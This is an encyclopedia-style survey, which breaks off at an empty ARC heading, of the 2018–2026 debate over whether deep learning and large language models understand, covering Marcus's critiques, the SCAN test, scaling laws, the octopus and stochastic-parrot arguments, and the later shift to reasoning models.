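# The debate over whether AI understands, from deep learning's limits to large language models (2018–2026)

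## 2018–2019: What critics said deep learning could not do

In the debate over whether AI understands, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Developers train neural networks of many layers on examples, so that the networks learn patterns instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The debate mixes two questions: which tasks such systems will come to perform, and whether a system that performs a task understands anything. The answer to the second depends on what "understands" means. Some people define understanding by what a system can reliably do, others by inner models of the world or by contact with it.

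In 2018 and 2019 the debate was mainly about performance. Since 2012 neural networks had become the leading approach to speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation, and critics tried to identify the abilities they still lacked. The best-known critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had studied the limits of neural networks since the 1990s.

### Networks, language models and symbols

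A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with connections of adjustable strength between them. Input units represent pixels or words, for example, output units represent possible answers, and hidden layers lie in between. To build a system that reads handwritten digits, developers give the network many images with the correct labels, rather than rules for recognizing each digit. An algorithm called back-propagation adjusts the connections until a given image tends to produce the right label. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, calls the result a mapping from inputs to outputs.

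A language model applies the same procedure to text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts its connections to make the piece that actually came next more probable. People do not have to label the text, because the next piece is already in it. After training, a user can type an opening and the model extends it piece by piece. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, continued stories this way.

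Symbol manipulation is the older approach, and ordinary software still runs on it. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) breaks it down into variables, the values they can take, the binding of a value to a variable, and operations over variables. A rule such as y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers no one has ever put into it. The weakness of symbol manipulation is that it includes no account of how a system could learn a new rule.

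In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received, f(x) = x, with the numbers in binary and only even numbers in the training set. The networks handled even numbers that were new to them, but given 15 they returned 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had only been trained to produce 0, and it did the same for 15. The networks could interpolate among their training examples but could not extrapolate beyond them. Researchers now usually call the missing ability out-of-distribution generalisation. Marcus's networks were tiny by later standards. He granted that convolution, a wiring scheme common in image recognition, solves one version of the problem by letting a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, but he saw no general solution.

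The same difficulty arises in language with compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus released *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on 2 January 2018, after several years of big promises about the field. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, had predicted that neural networks would soon outperform radiologists.

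Two of the ten concerns are that deep learning needs a great deal of data and that what a network learns transfers poorly. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word immediately, without many examples. On transfer, DeepMind's Atari-playing system had apparently discovered that tunnelling through the wall is the best tactic in the game Breakout. But a more efficient successor failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the system did not really understand what a tunnel or a wall is. He based this on a performance test, so "understand" here means having a concept that still works when the situation changes slightly.

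Four more criticisms concern structure and reasoning. Networks of the time treated a sentence as a string of words, with no direct representation of one clause inside another. They struggled with open-ended inference, where the answer is not in the text. For example, a reader has to grasp the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" to infer who is leaving whom. Networks also did not distinguish causation from correlation. They could easily learn that taller children know more words, but it was harder for them to learn that growing up explains both. Finally, there was no straightforward way to give a network prior knowledge, so a system that learned how towers of blocks fall had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels.

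The remaining four are about reliability. Engineers could not easily tell why a network gave a particular answer. Deep learning depended on a stable world, so it was better suited to the board game Go than to politics or economics. It was also easy to fool. One network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Finally, engineers could make a network work in a limited set of circumstances but could not guarantee how it would behave in others, which made it a poor component for larger systems.

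The evidence behind these concerns is uneven. Published experiments support the claims about transfer and fooling. For his claim about common sense, Marcus relied on nobody having tried deep learning, as far as he knew, on questions such as "if you stick a pin into a carrot, which of them has the hole?" Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the state of the art rather than prove a limit.

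He concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" if the field is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines with human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but that there was no need to abandon it. He saw it as one tool among many, strong at perceptual classification, and wanted to combine it with symbolic systems.

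### The SCAN test

The clearest evidence for the critics came from *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left, then jump, and "walk twice" means walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, at the time the standard design for machine translation, to turn commands into actions. They tried 180 variants to rule out an unlucky choice of design.

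What varied between the experiments was how the test commands differed from the training commands.

| What was new in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Action sequences longer than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on the bare command | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on the bare command | 1.2% |

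In the last test, the network was trained on commands such as "walk", "walk twice" and "run twice", but saw "jump" only by itself. It was then tested on commands such as "jump twice", and the variant that had done best overall scored 0.08%. The network did much better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs inside other commands, such as "walk left", so it had plenty of examples of how that action combines with others. It had no such examples for jumping. When Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations, they found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command.

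Accuracy improved gradually with more examples. With 8 different "jump" combinations in the training set, accuracy on the others reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A system that had extracted the rule "x twice means do x, then do x" would not need the extra examples. Lake and Baroni inferred that the networks could not extract systematic rules, and suggested that this helps explain why they need so much data.

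They also anticipated the objection that the failure was unsurprising. Statistical learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and nothing in the training data indicated that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), João Loula and colleagues criticised the original test and designed a fairer one around new arrangements of familiar words. They found considerably more systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were not systematic.

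By 2022, the SCAN result no longer described what networks could do. That year, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported that a GPT-3 model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN when its prompt showed it how to break commands into parts, compared with 16% when the prompt gave ordinary step-by-step examples. The 2022 result is weaker evidence that a model finds the rules unaided, because people supplied the method.

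### "Exactly zero" and the bitter lesson

Marcus's paper drew replies within a day. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called it disappointing. He wrote that networks learn internal representations as well as mappings, and that neural translation works better than anything symbolic AI ever produced. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". He also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples.

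Dietterich's point about translation is correct, but Marcus had already acknowledged the progress there, and it does not bear on extrapolation. LeCun's point looks stronger in retrospect. Marcus did discuss learning without labels, including LeCun's own idea of training a network to predict the next frame of a video, but he expected the main problems to remain, with systems still needing large amounts of data and lacking explicit variables. Language models are trained the same way, except that they predict the next word instead of the next frame, and the case for them would soon rest on how much they could learn from that one task.

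Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, made a more general argument against Marcus's programme. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew on 70 years of AI research to conclude that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He argued that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a typical project, general methods overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. In his view, researchers should build in only the capacity to find and capture complexity, because the world's complexity is endless.

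Marcus answered in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games, speech recognition and object classification. He expected computation alone to give patchy results in open domains such as interpreting news stories, which lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game like Go. This was a gap in Sutton's generalization, since in early 2019 there was no clear success in an open domain to cite. Marcus's objection also made the disagreement testable, by applying more computation to open domains.

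### Bengio, Marcus and the case for hybrids

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, was closer to Marcus's position than LeCun or Sutton. He told an interviewer in late 2018 that he wanted to build on deep learning but that it had to be extended to reasoning, causality and exploration of the world. Marcus said in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that he agreed with virtually every word. The two debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reports that Marcus later described the question between them as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for AGI.

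Bengio and Marcus held similar views on that question. Bengio had written with colleagues that current methods seem weak when they must generalise beyond the training distribution, and Marcus quoted the sentence with approval. Borrowing terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Bengio said networks were good at fast, intuitive "system 1" thinking but poor at slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), which came after the debate, calls larger datasets and more computing important but insufficient.

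Bengio and Marcus disagreed about the remedy. Bengio looked for it within neural networks. Goyal and Bengio proposed adding built-in preferences, or inductive biases, that push a network to divide its knowledge into reusable pieces, to represent causes, and to let each piece depend on only a few variables. Marcus was sympathetic but did not think this would be enough. He wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic machinery that has explicit variables and operations over them.

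This is the original case for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI, in which a robust system needs networks to learn from data and symbols to generalise beyond it, since neither can do both. Marcus could point to working examples such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines networks that judge positions with a symbolic search through possible moves, and plays worse without the search. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) adds a theoretical reason, which is that the networks of the day could represent simple logical propositions but not the full logic of statements about "every" and "some". It describes one way round this, in which developers turn a logical statement into a score between 0 and 1 and train the network to satisfy the statement. Marcus admitted, however, that the hybrids of the 1990s never caught on and that their results were not compelling.

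It is hard to say how deeply Marcus and Bengio disagreed, partly because they did not agree on what deep learning is. By Marcus's account, Bengio spoke in the debate of networks that could pass variables by name, a standard technique in symbolic programming. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) found common ground on hybrid systems and differences over terminology and history. The definition of deep learning affects how the claim that it is not enough can later be judged. If the term covers whatever practitioners add to a network, the claim can never come true, but if it covers only the networks of 2018, almost any improvement would confirm it. The AI researcher Ashok Goel thought the labels themselves were misleading, because the symbolic school cares about knowledge and its use in reasoning, not about symbols as such.

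### What would have counted as progress

To Sutton, progress meant agents that discover things for themselves, using methods that improve as computation grows. He would give little credit to gains that came from building in human knowledge. Bengio wanted networks that adapt quickly, from a few examples, to situations unlike those in training. He and Goyal explicitly contrasted this goal with scoring well on a test set drawn from the same data as the training set.

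In 2018, Marcus proposed four challenges, all concerning what a system does. A system should watch any video or read any text and answer open-ended questions about it, such as what the protagonist wants. It should answer school science questions that require more than a web search. It should learn many games and use what it learned from one in the next. A robot should put up a tent or assemble an IKEA shelf from the instructions. He thought no single challenge would be sufficient.

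By early 2020 Marcus was also calling for AI systems to have a detailed internal model of the world, updated as events unfold. Without one, he wrote, a system would never understand what is going on. He argued that GPT-2 had no such model, and again cited its mistakes as evidence. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 said there were now seventeen.

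## 2020–2022: GPT-3, the case for scale and "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In May 2020, three months after Marcus criticized GPT-2, OpenAI described its successor, GPT-3. The new model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether greater size would let a model do tasks it had not been trained to do.

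Before GPT-3, developers usually retrained a language model for each new task on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user wrote the task into the prompt, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model continued the text without further training. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was as good as that of any model trained for the quiz that also had to answer without looking anything up.

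GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, as people can with Marcus's "schmister". It also translated, answered questions and did three-digit sums. The debate shifted from deep learning in general to large language models (LLMs), which anyone with access could test for mistakes on any subject.

Brown and colleagues were fairly cautious about GPT-3. They could not tell whether the examples in a prompt taught it a new task or only helped it recognise one from its training. It had trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and it did poorly at judging whether one sentence implies another. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images. Marcus's diagnosis was similar, but he proposed a different remedy.

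### The scaling law

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to build something so large. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on text held back from training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

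L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16% whatever the starting size. Doubling them cuts the loss by 5%. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model typically assigns the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten. At 15 billion the loss is 1.93, or about one in seven. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

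The law therefore implies diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. The case for scale rested on the trend's regularity. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending over six orders of magnitude in model size, so a laboratory could estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. They also found that most extra computation should go into larger models, with ten times the computation calling for about five times the parameters and only twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this advice. The trend had to level off eventually because language is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down by about a trillion parameters, though they thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

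The scaling law describes only how well a model predicts text. The loss is an average that weights every piece of text equally, so a slightly better guess at a common word can lower it as much as getting a drug dose right. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They also warned that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, so abilities could improve faster than the loss as well as more slowly.

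Inferring understanding from prediction requires a further premise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had supplied one in 2019, when he told The New Yorker that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus quotes the remark in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). Critics rejected Sutskever's premise on two different grounds.

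### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller opposed the habit of describing language models as "understanding" text. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between that form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They wrote that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...".

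They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that speaker's place. Small talk goes well, since the octopus has seen plenty of it. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

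The story combines a claim about meaning with a forecast about performance. The claim follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. If meaning is a link between words and things outside language, and the training data contains only words, then the data does not contain the link. One can dispute this by defining meaning differently, or by arguing that people's descriptions of bears and sticks preserve enough of the world's structure for a system to recover the link. The forecast is that a system trained on text will fail when it needs to reason about an unfamiliar situation. A model that gave good advice about the bear would be evidence against the forecast, but not against the definition.

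Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper describes a language model as a system that strings together word sequences from its training data according to their probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the harms and financial costs of such models. It recommends weighing a model's environmental impact and financial cost before building it, documenting training data carefully, and pursuing research other than ever larger models. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google said she had resigned.

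Marcus also thought that GPT-2 understood nothing, but he did not accept that learning only from text was the obstacle. In The Gradient he called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had never seen images, since people learn from text alone all the time. His example was the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which a reader grasps without a picture. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader already knows about babies and shoes. Their objection implies that a system needs contact with something beyond text, while Marcus's implies that it needs a different internal design.

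### Grape juice

Marcus based his case on GPT-2's failures. He agreed that it wrote fluently and could continue "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But for someone who grew up on Mykonos, a Greek island, it offered "Creole", and when he described two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had presented in December 2019. He replied to Sutskever that "prediction does not equal understanding", since an audience can follow a line of Shakespeare that nobody predicted. That example shows that people can understand without predicting well, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that a machine could not predict perfectly without understanding.

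When GPT-3 came out, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked OpenAI for access and did not get it. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts. The best-known one appeared in their August 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article, "GPT-3, Bloviator". In it, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and cannot smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story with you drinking the juice, then added, "You are now dead." In its responses to other prompts, someone saws a door in half to get a table into a room, and a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They thought that phrases about death often follow phrases like those in the juice story, regardless of what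 is in the glass.

The full results support this explanation more strongly than the grape juice example alone. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) also tried bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in the same story. With GPT-3 set to return its most probable continuation, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three versions. These answers counted as successes, but the model was treating grape juice and bleach in much the same way.

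Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had picked the prompts by hand. They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones the game handled well. Of the 157 tests they published, 71 were successes, 70 were failures and 16 were flawed, and they called these numbers "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 could fail badly at simple things, but not how often it did.

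Another objection is that the prompts read like stories, and GPT-3 continued them as stories. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put Marcus's old GPT-2 questions into a conversation with a fictional Stephen Hawking who answers correctly, and GPT-3 then got them right. Marcus and Davis had likewise found that GPT-3 chose "safe" when they presented the grape juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reply if understanding means reliable performance. If it means having the relevant knowledge, even if the model does not always use it, a right answer under one wording is at least some evidence of understanding, and wrong answers under another do not cancel that evidence.

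### The 2022 essay

Marcus made the broader case against scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. The essay opens with Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, which Hinton expected to come true within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He argued that deep learning works best where rough results are good enough, as in tagging photos, and is dangerous where one error can kill someone.

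Marcus's claim about scaling is more tentative than his title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He also said that scaling laws are observations that "might not hold forever", and compared them to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. The comparison does not support him much, since Moore's law held for decades before it slowed. He also did not say how small the gains would have to become to count as a wall. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a claim compatible with a great deal of further progress.

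Marcus's second claim in the essay is that scale improves the wrong quantity, because predicting words is not the same as the deep comprehension that AI would need. He is right that the scaling law describes prediction rather than comprehension, and Kaplan and colleagues had raised a version of this point themselves. But he leaves open how far comprehension improves along with prediction, and he offers no measure of comprehension that could settle the question.

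The third claim, that truthfulness and reasoning lag behind fluency, has the most direct evidence because it relies on comparisons between models of different sizes. Marcus cited DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, where the benefits of scale began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2022 Google paper, from which he concluded that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy. These results reflect what scaling had achieved by early 2022 and don't show whether other kinds of training could close the gap.

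Finally, Nautilus has Marcus arguing that hybrids of networks and symbols are the best way forward, for four reasons:

- Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and it would be wasteful to relearn it from scratch.
- Deep learning still struggles with domains as orderly as arithmetic, so a combination may be more powerful than either part.
- Symbols are better at several basic jobs, including multi-step reasoning, exact calculation and searching databases.
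- Networks are hard to inspect, and a hybrid could be easier to interpret.

The first reason is a weaker objection to language models than to other networks, because his examples (recipes and history) are available as text, which language models train on. The second and third reasons were fair descriptions of the models of the time.

Marcus's main evidence was the NetHack Challenge of 2021. In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, the player explores a dungeon that is newly generated for each game, so memorising the map does not help. A purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that it won because the game requires reasoning about objects and their relations in unfamiliar situations. The result is striking, but it favours symbols alone rather than a hybrid. NetHack also has fixed rules, so Marcus's own objection to Sutton's examples applies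 here.

### Alexander's reply and Marcus's answer

In the weeks after the essay, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 impressed many people. Marcus later said in a presentation that by May, ridiculing scepticism had become a meme. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the most careful case against him in *My Bet* (June 2022), written after he agreed to a bet with a reader about image generators.

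Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model that does amazing things, and someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks need true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. To support this, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 a sample of the prompts that GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had failed, and it got most of them right. He allowed that models might still lack some essential kind of intelligence, but wrote that none of Marcus's examples had identified it, because each of them got fixed.

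In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly. He said that individual examples had been fixed but the general problems had not, and he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models still had no internal model of the world, so he and Davis could still break them easily. Davis had just told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked it to think step by step about when the cow would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months. Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) added that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have noticed anything getting worse.

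Marcus's and Alexander's positions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because old failures can disappear while new ones of the same kind turn up, and Alexander expected GPT-4 to have flaws too. Deciding between them would require knowing how often models fail on questions that neither side had chosen to make its case, and whether that rate falls towards the human rate as models grow. Neither man had those figures. Marcus also did not say how rare failures would have to become before he would count a general problem as solved, which left him open to the charge of moving the goalposts. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* makes that charge against critics in general, saying they simply shift the definition of "intelligent". Marcus's defence was that his goalposts had been in print since 2019, in *Rebooting AI*, the book he wrote with Davis.

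They also disagreed about how much the failures could prove. *Open Thread 228*, on Alexander's blog, records that Marcus objected to being described as thinking that GPT's performance "proves" his point. He answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so" in the subtitle. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do. But he wrote that the main purpose of human language is to express and perceive intentions, not to extend text. This returns to Bender and Koller's argument, which correcting the models' mistakes would not answer.

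### A field divided in half

Specialists were no closer to agreement. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey that year of active researchers in natural-language processing. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result doesn't show whether respondents thought GPT-3 understood language. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a non-trivial sense, so some of the disagreement may be about the meaning of "understand".

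Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps. One holds that the models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. Some of its members argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so text could supply much of that meaning. The other camp holds that a system with no experience or mental model of the world cannot understand, however fluent it is. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one. This camp attributes the impression that models understand to people's readiness to see understanding in anything that produces humanlike language, known as the Eliza effect after a simple 1960s chatbot.

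Benchmarks could not easily show which view was right. BERT, a Google language model, came close to human scores on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. Without those clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer expected larger models to find subtler shortcuts that people would not notice. They thought that human understanding was based on concepts, meaning compact mental models of how causes work, and that the language models of 2022 mostly lacked such concepts. But they also asked whether statistical correlations on a large enough scale might serve the same purpose, and whether it would then still make sense to call them shortcuts.

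## 2022–2026: How positions changed from ChatGPT to reasoning models

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and within weeks millions of people could test the critics' claims. Its model came from the GPT-3 line, with further training on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Users still found mistakes easily, though prompts published as examples of failure often stopped producing errors within months. The argument moved from whether a model could do a task to whether doing it showed understanding.

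Tests of "theory of mind" measure the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one classic test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written problems of this kind as six-year-olds do. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person still could not see the popcorn. Other researchers later removed many such errors by spelling out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. This suggests that the errors came more from missing knowledge about transparent bags than from lacking the concept of belief, although people do not need this explained to them.

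### Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made a striking public reversal. In June 2022 he described GPT-3 as "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist. He and a colleague had asked it absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that it had no concepts, only a huge store of text to draw on, and no sense of when it was babbling. Users soon found that GPT-3 rejected many such questions if the prompt warned that some would be nonsense. But the warning sometimes also led it to reject a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents.

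A year later, in Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called it misleading to say that everything such systems produce is meaningless. He had held for decades that symbols mean something when they track things in the world coherently and consistently over a long time, and he now thought chatbots passed that test much of the time. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He still mentioned a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false because n = 1 gives 4. He based his view on a long run of AI successes, from chess and Go to translation, and on his own impression of the chatbots' answers, rather than on a new test.

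Hofstadter's later statements are more skeptical. In July 2023 The Decoder (2023) quoted his warning against treating systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities on the world. By mid-2025 he had written to a reader that chatbots' claims to be conscious sounded like recycled science fiction and that he saw nothing in them resembling genuine thinking. Marcus published the letter in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. It concerns a particular kind of text that people kept sending him, so it is not a retraction of what he said about GPT-4, but the two are in some tension.

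Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how capable AI was and how soon it would surpass people. He left Google in May 2023 and told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be, as Fortune (2023) reported. The same month, he estimated that AI smarter than people was 5 to 20 years away, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50. In another interview covered by Fortune (2023), he said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hinton suggested that the networks might have a better way of learning. His comparison leaves out how much text the networks train on. They learn less from each sentence than a brain does, even though they get more from each connection.

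Yoshua Bengio gave a similar reason for his alarm. He told WNYC Studios in 2023 that he had signed an open letter that March, asking laboratories to pause their most powerful systems, because the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. Both he and Hinton were forecasting what AI would be able to do, so neither needed a new theory of understanding.

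### Bender, LeCun and Marcus

Emily Bender defines meaning as a link between words and things outside language, so better scores could not have changed her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Many newer models train on images and sound as well as text, which complicates her argument.

In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (November 2023), Marcus describes Yann LeCun as one of the first technology leaders to switch "from cheerleader to skeptic". LeCun's own statements look more consistent. In May 2022 he defended deep learning by mocking the idea that it was hitting a wall. That August he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Much as in 2018, he wanted deep networks that learn how the physical world behaves,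 for instance from video. As an example of what language leaves out, he had said in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. LeCun did not change his conclusion, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build models of the world.

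In the same 2023 post, Marcus granted that GPT-4 was "surely better" but denied that higher scores were foundational progress. His evidence was again that models still made things up and said ridiculous things. He later explained more clearly what he thought was missing. In Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, he distinguished the list of all even numbers from the abstract meaning of "even number", and said that neural networks work with the list. By this standard, a system understands a rule if it can apply the rule to cases far from any it has seen.

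### What reasoning models added

Scaling up pre-training means making a model larger and giving it more text to predict. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, also go through a different kind of training. The developer gives a pre-trained model problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out many attempts, so nobody has to supply the steps, and reinforcement learning adjusts its connections to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. When a user later asks a question, the model works through it at length in writing before answering, and more computation at that point usually gives better results.

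The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone raised one of its models' scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training did not make the network any larger.

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, treated the turn to reasoning as an admission that pure scaling had failed, arguing that companies were changing course because extra data and chips no longer brought the old returns. He agreed that reasoning was "the next big thing" and would help with some problems, but expected it to work mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of checked data. He doubted that it would work on open-ended, real-world problems, citing an earthquake in Montana that the latest Grok model had invented.

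### ARC

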